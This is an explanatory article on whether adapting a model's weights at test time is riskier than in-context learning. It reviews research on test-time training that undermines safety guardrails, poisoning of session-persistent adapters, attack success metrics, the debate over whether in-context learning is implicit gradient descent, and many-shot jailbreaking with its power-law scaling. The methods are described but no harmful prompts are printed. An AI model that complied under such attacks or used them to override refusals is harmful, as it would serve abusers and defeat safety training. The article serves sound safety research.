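# Is adapting a model's weights at test time riskier than in-context learning?

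## What does each method change, and what would make one riskier?

A large language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learned in training and that determine how it turns input into output. The context is all the text the model reads when it answers, including the developer's system prompt, the conversation so far, and any examples or documents.

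In-context learning (ICL) and test-time training (TTT) both adapt a trained model to an unfamiliar task. In ICL, the user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, which changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. In TTT, the system changes the weights by briefly training the model on the query, or on data that came with it, before the model answers. Researchers developed both methods to make models more useful, and only later began asking whether TTT brings dangers that ICL does not. Most of the direct evidence on that question dates from 2026 and comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

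Changing a model's weights at test time could be riskier because its refusals depend on those weights. After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, developers add safety training, which adjusts the weights so that the model, among other things, refuses harmful requests. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) examines whether the effects of safety training last once a service starts changing the weights for each query. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, but it isn't harmless, because a prompt can also override refusals.

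### One query by both routes

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. For language models it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is 2.3; at 0.5 it is 0.69. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

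θ′ = θ − η ∇L(D; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, D for the training text, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step.

TTT often leaves most of the weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach and remove. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. For example, if W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 64, B is 4,096 × 64 and A is 64 × 4,096. Together they hold about 524,000 numbers, about 3% as many as W.

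*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tests both methods on the same examples, so its set-up is useful to follow. One of its tasks, from a collection of 27 hard reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, is to supply the brackets that would close a given string of brackets. Suppose the user has ten solved strings and one unsolved.

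ICL consists only of putting the ten solved strings in the prompt, followed by the unsolved one, and having the model continue the text.

Under TTT, the system first turns the ten solved strings into practice problems. It holds one out, puts the other nine before it as a prompt, and computes the loss on the held-out answer. In the version that worked best, the loss also includes the answers among the nine. The system repeats this across forty random shuffles, varying which string is held out and the order of the rest. It then trains a fresh rank-64 adapter with gradient steps on these problems. Finally, it puts the ten solved strings into the prompt, exactly as under ICL, and the model answers with the adapter attached.

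TTT here supplements ICL, so the model is trained on the same text that it then sees in its context.

The extra training helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on BIG-Bench Hard. The model scored 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten in the prompt, and 57.8% with TTT added. Much of that last gain depended on the practice problems, since accuracy reached only 51.5% when Akyürek and colleagues trained directly on the ten input-output pairs. Twelve of the 27 tasks improved by at least two points, but two got worse by at least that much. One of those two was evaluating Boolean expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

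### TTT as an operator, and its three forms

Antonelli and colleagues write TTT as an operator that takes weights, adaptation data and settings and returns new weights:

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

The settings λ include the learning rate and the number of gradient steps. ICL has no counterpart to λ. A user can lengthen or reword a prompt, but can't set how strongly the model learns from it. With TTT, the same data can leave a model almost unchanged or change it drastically, depending on the λ that the provider chose or let the customer choose. Any claim that TTT is riskier than ICL is therefore a claim about some range of settings. An attacker who controls D or λ also has some control over θ′.

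TTT methods differ mainly in what they use as D. Some learn from the prompt itself, as in Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. Their target is long documents, where models often miss a relevant passage that is plainly there. To produce each token, a model compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector for every earlier token, and the normalised scores decide how much each earlier token contributes (its "value" vector carries the contribution). In a long document, many irrelevant tokens score nearly as well as the relevant one. Bansal and colleagues prove that if m of them come within Δ of its score, the relevant token's share of attention is at most

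1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ))

With a thousand distractors within 2 of the top score, that is under 1%.

Query-only TTT passes the document through the model once and stores the keys and values. It then picks a random span of 128 tokens from the document, computes the loss on predicting that span, and updates only the matrices that produce query vectors. The model answers after 32 such steps. On Qwen3-4B, average scores on parts of two long-document benchmarks rose by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points, and the method also beat a baseline that used the same amount of computation to write out reasoning. Scores rose less on summarisation. These results are better evidence that the method works than the accompanying proof that a gradient step pulls the query towards the relevant key. The proof assumes a loss that already singles out that key, whereas the method trains on random spans.

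The bracket task illustrates learning from supplied examples. Akyürek and colleagues also tried this kind of learning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles with two to seven solved examples each. A fine-tuned 8B model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, though some of that gain may have come from a voting procedure they added at the answering stage.

The remaining form learns from a reward, a score that the system computes at test time. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on one hard problem while it tries to solve it. One such problem was to write fast code for a graphics processor, with a reward proportional to the inverse of the code's running time. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 candidate solutions, a program runs and scores them, and a gradient step makes the best ones more likely. The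 system also stores good candidates in a buffer and starts later attempts from them. The objective gives much more weight to the highest-scoring solutions, because the user wants one excellent solution rather than a good average.

With the open model gpt-oss-120b and a rank-32 adapter, TTT's best code ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The same model with frozen weights and the same number of attempts, 25,600, got no lower than 5,390. That baseline is a weak stand-in for ICL because it couldn't learn from its earlier attempts. A search program called OpenEvolve is closer to ICL, since it feeds past attempts back to a frozen model through the prompt. On a classic number theory problem where the aim is to lower an upper bound, OpenEvolve reached 0.380965 and TTT reached 0.380876. But OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses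 were cut off, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution, so some of the gap may come from the truncation.

A reward doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each question 64 times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. They compared the adapted model with the unadapted one, not with the same model under a better prompt, so the result doesn't measure any gain over ICL. The method also trains on a whole benchmark at once, which raises the questions of how long an update lasts and whom it serves.

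### How long an update lasts

In episodic TTT, the system resets the weights after each query, so no weight changes carry over from one user's query to the next. Antonelli and colleagues treat this reset as standard practice and assume it throughout.

Session-persistent TTT keeps the adapter for the length of a conversation and discards it when the session ends. As *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines it, the model answers message qₜ with the current adapter, φₜ₋₁, and then takes a gradient step on qₜ to produce φₜ, the adapter for the next message. In the paper's twelve-message conversations, the final answer comes from weights that the eleven earlier messages have shaped.

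A shared update uses one set of adapted weights for several tasks or users. Zuo and colleagues' method shares an update across the questions of a benchmark. Akyürek and colleagues compared a single shared adapter with one per task and found that sharing lowered performance on the visual puzzles but raised it on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks resemble each other. Sharing matters for safety because one person's data can affect another person's answers.

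### How researchers count harmful answers

Tests of refusals mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, normally another language model, counts as harmful compliance. ASR@10 is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten sampled responses is harmful compliance.

Suppose a tester sends five harmful requests, ten times each. The model complies every time with one of them, once each with two others, and never with the remaining two. Twelve of the fifty responses are harmful, so the ASR is 24%. Three of the five requests succeeded at least once, so the ASR@10 is 60%. The two measures can differ by a larger factor. If each response had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, the ASR would be about 5% and the ASR@10 about 40%. ASR@10 suits cases where an attacker can retry, and Antonelli and colleagues emphasize it because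 they consider a single harmful response a failure.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers score responses differently. Antonelli and colleagues use Llama 3 70B to label each response safe or unsafe, and they count garbled output as safe. Feng and colleagues use a different model to score responses from 1 to 10 and count those that score 7 or above. They also report ASR@1, which uses the single response the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. It is safer to compare results with and without weight updates within the same paper.

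### Four meanings of "riskier"

If a study finds a higher attack success rate with test-time training than with in-context learning, the implications depend on what the study held constant. People who disagree about which method is riskier may be holding different things constant.

The easiest way to define "riskier" for testing is to hold the text constant. Two copies of a model receive the same words, one updates its weights while the other stays frozen, and researchers compare how often each complies. Feng and colleagues designed their experiment this way, giving both copies the same twelve user messages. Because each copy writes its own replies, the two conversations diverge, and the comparison measures the total effect of turning updates on, including any effect that passes through the replies. Such experiments can answer the question for the small open models that researchers have tested,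 but extending the answer to larger commercial models is an inference.

"Riskier" can also mean that the same attacker succeeds more often under one method than the other. Someone with a training interface can upload examples and often pick the learning rate, while someone with a chat window can only write messages. If the person with the training interface succeeds more often, some of the difference is due to TTT and some to better access. In two of the three attack settings that Antonelli and colleagues study, the attacker supplies training data in addition to the query; in Feng and colleagues' work, the attacker only sends messages. A fair comparison would give one attacker the best available attack under each method. The published evidence only partly does this, because the best prompt attacks keep changing, and using a weak one makes TTT look worse than it is.

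A provider deciding whether to offer TTT might care more about harm per unit of benefit. Seven extra points of accuracy could be worth a small rise in harmful compliance, particularly if the only other way to get them were a much longer prompt with problems of its own. To judge that, one would want both accuracy and ASR for the same model at each of a range of settings. Studies have mostly measured the two separately. Akyürek and colleagues measured accuracy on puzzles and reasoning tasks, while Antonelli and colleagues measured attack success, using different data and training settings. A learning rate that helps with brackets may or may not be far lower than one that breaks refusals. Of the four meanings, this one probably has the least evidence.

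Finally, each method could change how much harm a whole deployment causes. A commercial model has other safeguards around it, such as filters on incoming messages, checks on outgoing ones, and limits on who can train. TTT could badly weaken the model's own defenses yet add little harm if the service's filters still catch the attack. It could also weaken those defenses only slightly yet add a lot of harm, if the filters check only prompts and the damage comes through the weights. Researchers have tested individual safeguards in their own set-ups, which provides relevant evidence, but a direct answer would require measurements from a running service.

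### Who adapts weights in late 2026

Such services are hard to find in published work. In May 2026 Antonelli and colleagues wrote that no dedicated interface for TTT was available. They instead used Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the company Thinking Machines. A customer sends Tinker training data, sets the learning rate, rank and number of steps, and gets back an adapted model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran their discovery method on the same service, at roughly $500 a problem. So a determined customer can already do TTT by hand, by training an adapter for one problem, using it and then discarding it.

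The commercial services that companies describe update weights less often, and each update serves many queries. Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era*, an undated company post, describes its work for Trajectory, a firm that retrains models on records of how customers use them. New LoRA adapters arrive about hourly. The system merges each one into the base model, checks it, and sends it part of the live traffic to compare it with the previous version. A customer can have its own model, but every query between updates uses the same weights. Baseten plans to add the ability to choose an adapter for each request but has not yet built it. Together AI's *The production platform for open weight AI inference*, from mid-2026, announces a closed beta for custom training whose results customers can put straight into production. Both are fine-tuning services, and in the terms above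 they are closer to shared updates than to episodic ones. Feng and colleagues built the session-persistent chat service that they attack from open-weight models for their experiment.

Updates per query have been slow to arrive partly because they are expensive to run. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a single gradient step on all the weights over a 100,000-token document takes as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. Baseten adds that most techniques for serving models cheaply depend on fixed weights, as does the ordinary practice of answering many users in one batch. Industrial researchers are still working on such updates. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, presents a method that updates a subset of the weights during inference. *RW-TTT* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for serving several streams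 with changing weights together. With eight streams on one graphics processor, the system produced 274.61 tokens a second in total, 9.31 times the rate of handling them one after another. It also has to check, for every request, that the weights in use belong to that request and are the current version.

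## Is in-context learning already a hidden weight update?

A sceptic could dismiss the worry about test-time training without running an experiment. Several papers argue that a model that reads examples is, in effect, already training on them. If so, TTT only makes explicit something that happens whenever a model reads a prompt. This parity argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In-context learning works like gradient descent on the model's weights.
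2. Methods that work alike carry like risks.
3. So TTT, which is gradient descent on the model's weights, adds no new kind of risk.

The first premise is ambiguous. Some researchers prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, could carry out gradient descent internally. Others claim that trained language models actually do this. A third group proves that for any prompt, some change to the weights would have the same effect. This last claim has the best support but is the furthest from what the sceptic needs.

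### How attention can imitate a gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) construct an attention layer whose output equals the result of one gradient step. Their task is linear regression. The context contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow an unknown rule y = Wx, and the model must predict y for a new input x. Gradient descent would start from a guess W₀, measure the squared errors, and change the guess by

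ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

This changes the prediction for the new input by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

The dot product xᵢ · x is a single number, which is large when the two inputs point in similar directions. The second formula adds up the examples' errors, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, so it can be computed without storing an updated W. Attention computes the same kind of sum, with each value weighted by how well its key matches the query. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights for an attention layer that make x the query, the xᵢ the keys and the errors the values, with η/N as a scaling factor.

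Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is to double the input. Let W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2. A gradient step moves W from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which gives a prediction of 3 for the input 3. The attention layer gets the same prediction without computing W. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and outputs 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The right answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance, and a second layer can take a second step.

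The construction is simpler than a real transformer. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns match scores into positive shares that add up to one. It also puts each input and its label into a single token, whereas ordinary text spreads them over separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier layer could copy each label to where it's needed, but they managed to train such a model only when that layer had a softmax.

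To test whether training finds suitable weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained small models on a stream of random regression tasks. A model with one linear attention layer made nearly the same predictions as one well-tuned gradient step, even on inputs from outside its training range. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the constructed ones. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. The match was weaker in models with softmax and the usual normalisation layers. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the optimal transformer in this kind of setting takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the step is rescaled by different amounts in different directions.

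These results are convincing for regression, but they give the sceptic little support, because the imitated step updates W, a small regression model, whereas TTT changes θ, the transformer's own weights. A transformer could take many internal steps on W without even simulating a change to the weights that safety training adjusted. Von Oswald and colleagues also expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

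### Do real language models do this?

The parity argument needs a claim about language models themselves, and Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, make one. They describe ICL as "implicit finetuning" of the whole model. Their derivation also removes the softmax, after which the output of an attention layer for a query vector q becomes

(U + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors of the tokens in the examples, and U is the matrix that the layer would effectively apply without any examples. The sum looks like a weight update because gradient descent on a linear layer also adds up products of two vectors, an error signal and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors "meta-gradients". But this is only an analogy, because the error signal in training comes from a loss, and nothing in the derivation connects a value vector to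 any loss.

Their evidence comes from experiments on two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. To keep fine-tuning close to ICL, they trained only the matrices that produce keys and values, and went through the examples once, in prompt order. On average, ICL corrected more than 85% of the original mistakes that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods also shifted the outputs of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity between the shifts was 0.19 for the smaller model, where 1 means the same direction and random shifts score about 0.

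The overlap in corrected mistakes is limited evidence of similarity, because ICL was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with ICL. With accuracy that high, ICL would get right most of what fine-tuning fixes, even if the two worked differently.

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) tested the similarity in directions by repeating the comparison on models with random weights. An untrained model can't learn from its context, so any similarity it shows can't come from in-context learning. On four of five datasets, untrained models scored at least as high as the trained one. Deutch and colleagues also found that Dai and colleagues had rescaled the vectors in a way that can inflate the score, so that even two unrelated random shifts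 can reach 0.25. On another measure, which compares changes in the model's attention, the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets. The reanalysis therefore removes much of the evidence for implicit fine-tuning but doesn't rule out implicit fine-tuning itself.

Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural difference that they call layer causality. When a model reads a prompt, information flows upwards, so the context can affect a layer only through the layers below it. In training, the gradient for an early layer depends on the error at the output, and so on every layer in between. The team designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer using only what is available at that layer. It resembled ICL more closely than ordinary gradient descent did, but the average similarity of the attention outputs only rose from 0.10 to 0.17. In practice, TTT uses ordinary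 gradients, so its updates to early layers depend on later layers, which doesn't happen in ICL.

### The objection from order

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that much of the literature proves that there are weights with which a transformer simulates gradient descent, but treats this as proof that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The regression models in these studies were trained specifically on sequences of examples, whereas a language model picks up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text.

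Shen and colleagues add that the constructed weights are very unlike real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also builds the number of examples, N, into a fixed matrix, although a real model must handle any number of them. Across checkpoints of another model, GPT-J, the ability to learn in context stayed about the same while the weights kept changing, which suggests it doesn't depend on one special setting of the weights.

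Shen and colleagues argue that ICL isn't equivalent to standard gradient descent, mainly because only ICL depends on the order of the examples. If training on the examples always gave the same output as reading them, reordering them would change both outputs by the same amount. But standard gradient descent averages the loss over all the examples before it takes a step, so their order has no effect. Order matters in ICL because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Shen and colleagues checked this on LLaMA-7B by presenting eight news classification examples in ten different orders, and the output probabilities varied much more under ICL than under gradient descent.

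Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent is also sensitive to order when it trains on the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. This is a good answer to the proof, which only covers averaging over the whole batch, but a weaker one to the experiment. Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common optimisers, and found that ICL was still considerably more sensitive to order than either. The result doesn't rule out every sequential learning algorithm as an account of ICL, but it counts against the ones people use for training, which are the ones that matter for TTT.

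Shen and colleagues then put one to eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples, and compared the ten most likely next tokens under each method. ICL's predictions matched fine-tuning's less closely than they matched ICL's own predictions with the examples reordered. The methods also differed in accuracy. Fine-tuning reached only 42% with eight news examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

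This comparison also has a weakness, because the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over a handful of examples, whereas Dai and colleagues used a single pass. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that so few examples lead to overfitting. They also found that models fine-tuned at different learning rates, or for different lengths of time, often agreed little with one another, so some of the gap between ICL and fine-tuning may come from how variable fine-tuning is. But that variability is also a problem for the parity argument. If the same examples produce quite different models depending on the training settings, ICL can't be equivalent to all of them, and the sceptic has to say which settings the claim covers.

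### An exact patch for one token

A different line of work avoids these objections by claiming less. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a language model's output with a context is the same as it would be without the context if its weights were changed in a certain way. They don't argue that the model runs any particular learning algorithm. They call the weight change implicit because the weights never actually change.

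A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token, followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. In the simplest version of the block, the context can affect the MLP only by changing the attention layer's output.

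Let a be the attention output for some token without the context, and a + d the output with it. With the context, the first step of the MLP gives W(a + d), which is Wa + Wd. To get the same result from a alone, one needs a change ΔW that satisfies

ΔW a = Wd

Consider a matrix of the form uaᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. Applied to a, it gives u(aᵀa), which is u‖a‖². So if u is Wd/‖a‖², the result is exactly Wd. The patch is therefore

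ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

provided that a isn't zero. A column times a row has rank one, so the patch has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Dherin and colleagues prove that of all the changes that satisfy the equation, this one has the smallest entries overall, measured by the sum of their squares.

For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 2), so the context changes the layer's input from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Then Wd = (0, 2) and ‖a‖² = 1, so ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The patched matrix W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (1, 2), which is the same output that W gives with the context.

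The patched matrix is guaranteed to reproduce the context's effect only for the token it was made for. If another token's attention output without the context is (0, 1), the patched matrix gives (0, 1), so the patch does nothing. If the context would have changed that output, say to (3, 1), the patch misses the change. For a third token, whose output without the context is (1, 1), the patched matrix gives (1, 3). It adds the same (0, 2) as before, whether or not the context would have had that effect on this token.

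The theorem now covers more realistic models. Real blocks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, so part of the context's effect bypasses the MLP. Dherin and colleagues account for this by also changing a bias vector that the MLP adds at the end. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), Innocenti and Achour extend the result from the last token to any position, from the first block to any block, and to the arrangement of normalisation layers that modern transformers use. Each position gets its own rank-one patch. They tested the formulas on small transformers that had learned linear regression.

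*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models. Goldwaser and colleagues derived patches for Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google whose MLPs lack the bias vector that the earlier proof relied on. One of their prompts asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model was not given the prompt, yet its next-token probabilities matched those of the original model given the prompt almost perfectly. This required a new set of patches for every token of the answer, and each set had to encode both the prompt and the answer so far.

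TTT, by contrast, produces one adapter, which then processes every token of the answer. Dherin and colleagues say that a single fixed update probably can't represent a context exactly in an ordinary transformer. To approximate one, they computed the exact patches for up to 100 sample queries and fitted one fixed patch to all of them. The fixed patch became more accurate on held-out queries as the number of samples grew. This is the nearest thing in this literature to a weight update that replaces a prompt, but the model was a single block trained on linear regression.

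### Why gradient descent need not find the patch

TTT picks weight updates that lower a loss, whether or not they match the effect of a prompt. So even if every prompt has a weight update with the same effect, that doesn't show that the updates TTT picks are safe.

Many weight updates can reproduce a context's effect on one token but behave differently on others. In the example above, adding 5 to the top right entry of the patched matrix makes its rows (1, 5) and (2, 1). The new matrix still maps (1, 0) to (1, 2), but it maps (0, 1) to (5, 1), while the original patch left (0, 1) unchanged. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would reproduce a given output, and they chose theirs partly because it changes the weights so little. Gradient descent on a piece of text would not necessarily produce the same update.

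For a loss on a single token, the gradient step on W is −η g aᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Like the patch, (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖², it has rank one and responds to the input direction a. But the patch moves the output along Wd, as the context would have, while the gradient step moves it along −g, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. These directions may be unrelated, and the two updates are equal only if −g points along Wd and the learning rate is right. With a loss over many tokens, the gradient step is a sum of such terms, which makes a match even less likely.

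An instruction also has different effects in a prompt and in a gradient step. A model that reads "Answer in French" in its prompt will usually answer in French. A gradient step on the same text makes the model more likely to produce those words, and affects the language of its replies only indirectly, if at all. TTT on worked examples is closer to ICL, because it trains the model to produce the answers.

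Dherin and colleagues show that their implicit updates can be written as a series of gradient steps, one for each token of the context. As they acknowledge, the form alone proves little. Any sequence of changes to a matrix is gradient descent on some loss if you can choose a new loss for every step. To get a change G, you can pick a linear loss whose gradient is −G/η, where η is the learning rate. The parity argument would be stronger with evidence that these losses resemble the ones people train on.

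Dherin and colleagues provide a little evidence of that kind. They took a transformer that had learned linear regression, fine-tuned its MLP weights on some examples, and compared the result with the implicit update from reading the same examples. The two updates lowered the error at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions, so for regression, gradient descent seems to find something close to the patch. Nobody has shown the same for a chat model given a request it should refuse, and the comparisons on language models by Deutch and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues give little reason to expect it.

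### Layers that store the context in weights

In some architectures the first premise is true by design. An attention layer without a softmax doesn't need to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It can add each product vkᵀ to a running matrix S, and a later query q then retrieves Sq. Everything the layer retains of the context is in S, and S is the same for every later token. Researchers call such a matrix "fast weights" because it changes as the model processes the context, while the trained weights stay fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues build on earlier work showing that attention without a softmax is equivalent to fast weights.

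A small modification turns this storage into training. The delta rule, a learning rule from 1960 that later researchers built into linear attention, stores only what the matrix doesn't yet predict:

S ← S + η (v − Sk) kᵀ

This is exactly one gradient step on the loss ½‖Sk − v‖². If S starts at zero and η is 1, the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2) produce the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), which is the patch from the earlier example. TTT layers extend the idea by using a small model as the memory and training it by gradient descent as the text comes in.

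Whether this counts as changing the model's weights depends on what the steps update. The layer builds S from the context, rather than learning it in training, and loses it with the context, much as an ordinary transformer does with its stored keys and values. The trained matrices that produce the keys, values and queries don't change. In this case, reading and training are the same process, so it would be odd to call one riskier than the other.

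Other designs take gradient steps on weights that pretraining has already set. End-to-end TTT does this with part of the MLP weights, using the ordinary next-token loss on a long context. In-Place TTT, from ByteDance and Peking University, also takes gradient steps on pretrained weights. These designs are closer to attaching an adapter to a chat model. One difference that could matter is that developers can train a model with the updates switched on, so that it learns to behave well after an update as well as before. An ordinary chat model that receives an adapter at test time hasn't been trained this way, unless its safety training happened to include such updates.

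### What is left of the parity argument

The first premise holds for linear regression and for layers that train their own memory. For ordinary language models, only a weaker version has good support, which is that for each token, some implicit weight update has the same effect as the context. That isn't enough for the conclusion, because none of these papers proves that every weight change has a matching context. With softmax attention, each head returns a weighted average of value vectors, which limits how far a prompt can push the input to the next layer. A gradient step on the weights has no such limit, because it grows with the learning rate.

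The second premise is doubtful even where the first is true. Two methods could have the same effect on one answer and still differ in how long the effect lasts, who controls its size, and how they change answers to unrelated requests. The patch example shows that updates with the same effect on one token can have different effects on the next, and safety training is supposed to hold for requests unrelated to the adaptation data.

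The sceptic is right that changing a model's weights isn't harmful in itself, and ICL isn't safe just because it leaves them unchanged. A prompt can change what a model does as thoroughly as some weight updates can. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance, which can override refusals without any training. But we can't tell from the theory whether the updates that TTT actually makes weaken refusals more than the same text does in a prompt, and that can only be tested with experiments on real models.

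## How far can a prompt alone override safety training?

Test-time training can only add to the harm that a prompt does alone. The best-studied attack that uses only a prompt is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

### From five examples to 256

The attack needs a long context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. The largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. On harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

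A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any of the attacks that come with HarmBench.

The evidence across companies is weaker. Anil and colleagues found that about 128 examples were enough to change the behaviour of Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, but they tested this with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. Giving the wrong answer to a personality question is a much smaller failure than explaining how to build a weapon, and might take far fewer examples to produce.

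The attack also had limits. Examples of discrimination alone didn't make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, although examples from a wide range of harm categories did. The basic attack also requires an interface that lets the attacker write the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's. Developer interfaces allowed this in 2024, but the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't. So the basic attack, like TTT on data the attacker supplies, needs more access than a chat window gives.

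### A power law

Counting harmful answers is a crude measure when they are rare, so Anil and colleagues also recorded the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is the loss from the first section applied to that answer. It falls as the number of examples, n, grows:

−log P = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful answer. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how fast extra examples make it more likely, and K is a floor that no number of examples can get below. When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C determining its intercept and α its slope.

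An invented example shows why the difference between intercept and slope matters. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of compliance after n examples is 8/√n, so C is 8, α is ½ and K is 0. After 4 examples it is 4, so the probability of compliance is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. The table compares this model with one that has double the intercept and one that has half the slope.

| Invented model | 4 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples | 4,096 examples |
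|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/√n | 2% | 37% | 61% | 88% |
| 16/√n (double the intercept) | 0.03% | 14% | 37% | 78% |
| 8/n^¼ (half the slope) | 0.3% | 6% | 14% | 37% |

Doubling the 8 quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs, so reaching a 37% probability takes 256 examples instead of 64. Halving the slope while keeping the 8 raises that number to 4,096. A floor would be better still, because if K were 3, the probability could never exceed 5%, however long the prompt.

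Anil and colleagues followed Claude models through ordinary safety training, both when the model learned from written replies and when it learned from rewards. Harmful answers became less likely at the start (the intercept), but extra examples still eroded refusals as quickly as before (the slope). The team then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples and rewarding harmless replies. This also changed the intercept but left the slope about the same. Anthropic acknowledged in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

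Delaying the attack may be enough if the necessary prompt becomes too long for the context window. But context windows keep growing, and Anil and colleagues found that the attack needed fewer examples when combined with another known jailbreak. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so the attack may get easier as models improve.

The same power law describes how models improve on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, as they see more examples. This suggests that the attack relies on the general ability to learn from a prompt. If so, a developer may not be able to remove the vulnerability without also making long prompts less useful.

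### Safety training as a low prior

Why would safety training lower the starting point but not the slope? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, suggest that a model treats its prompt as evidence about which task it is doing. It starts with a prior probability for each task and updates it with every example. With only two candidate behaviours, complying and refusing, Bayes' theorem gives

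odds of complying after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

where r is how many times likelier each example is under the complying behaviour than under the refusing one. Their full formula also has a coefficient for how much the model learns from each example.

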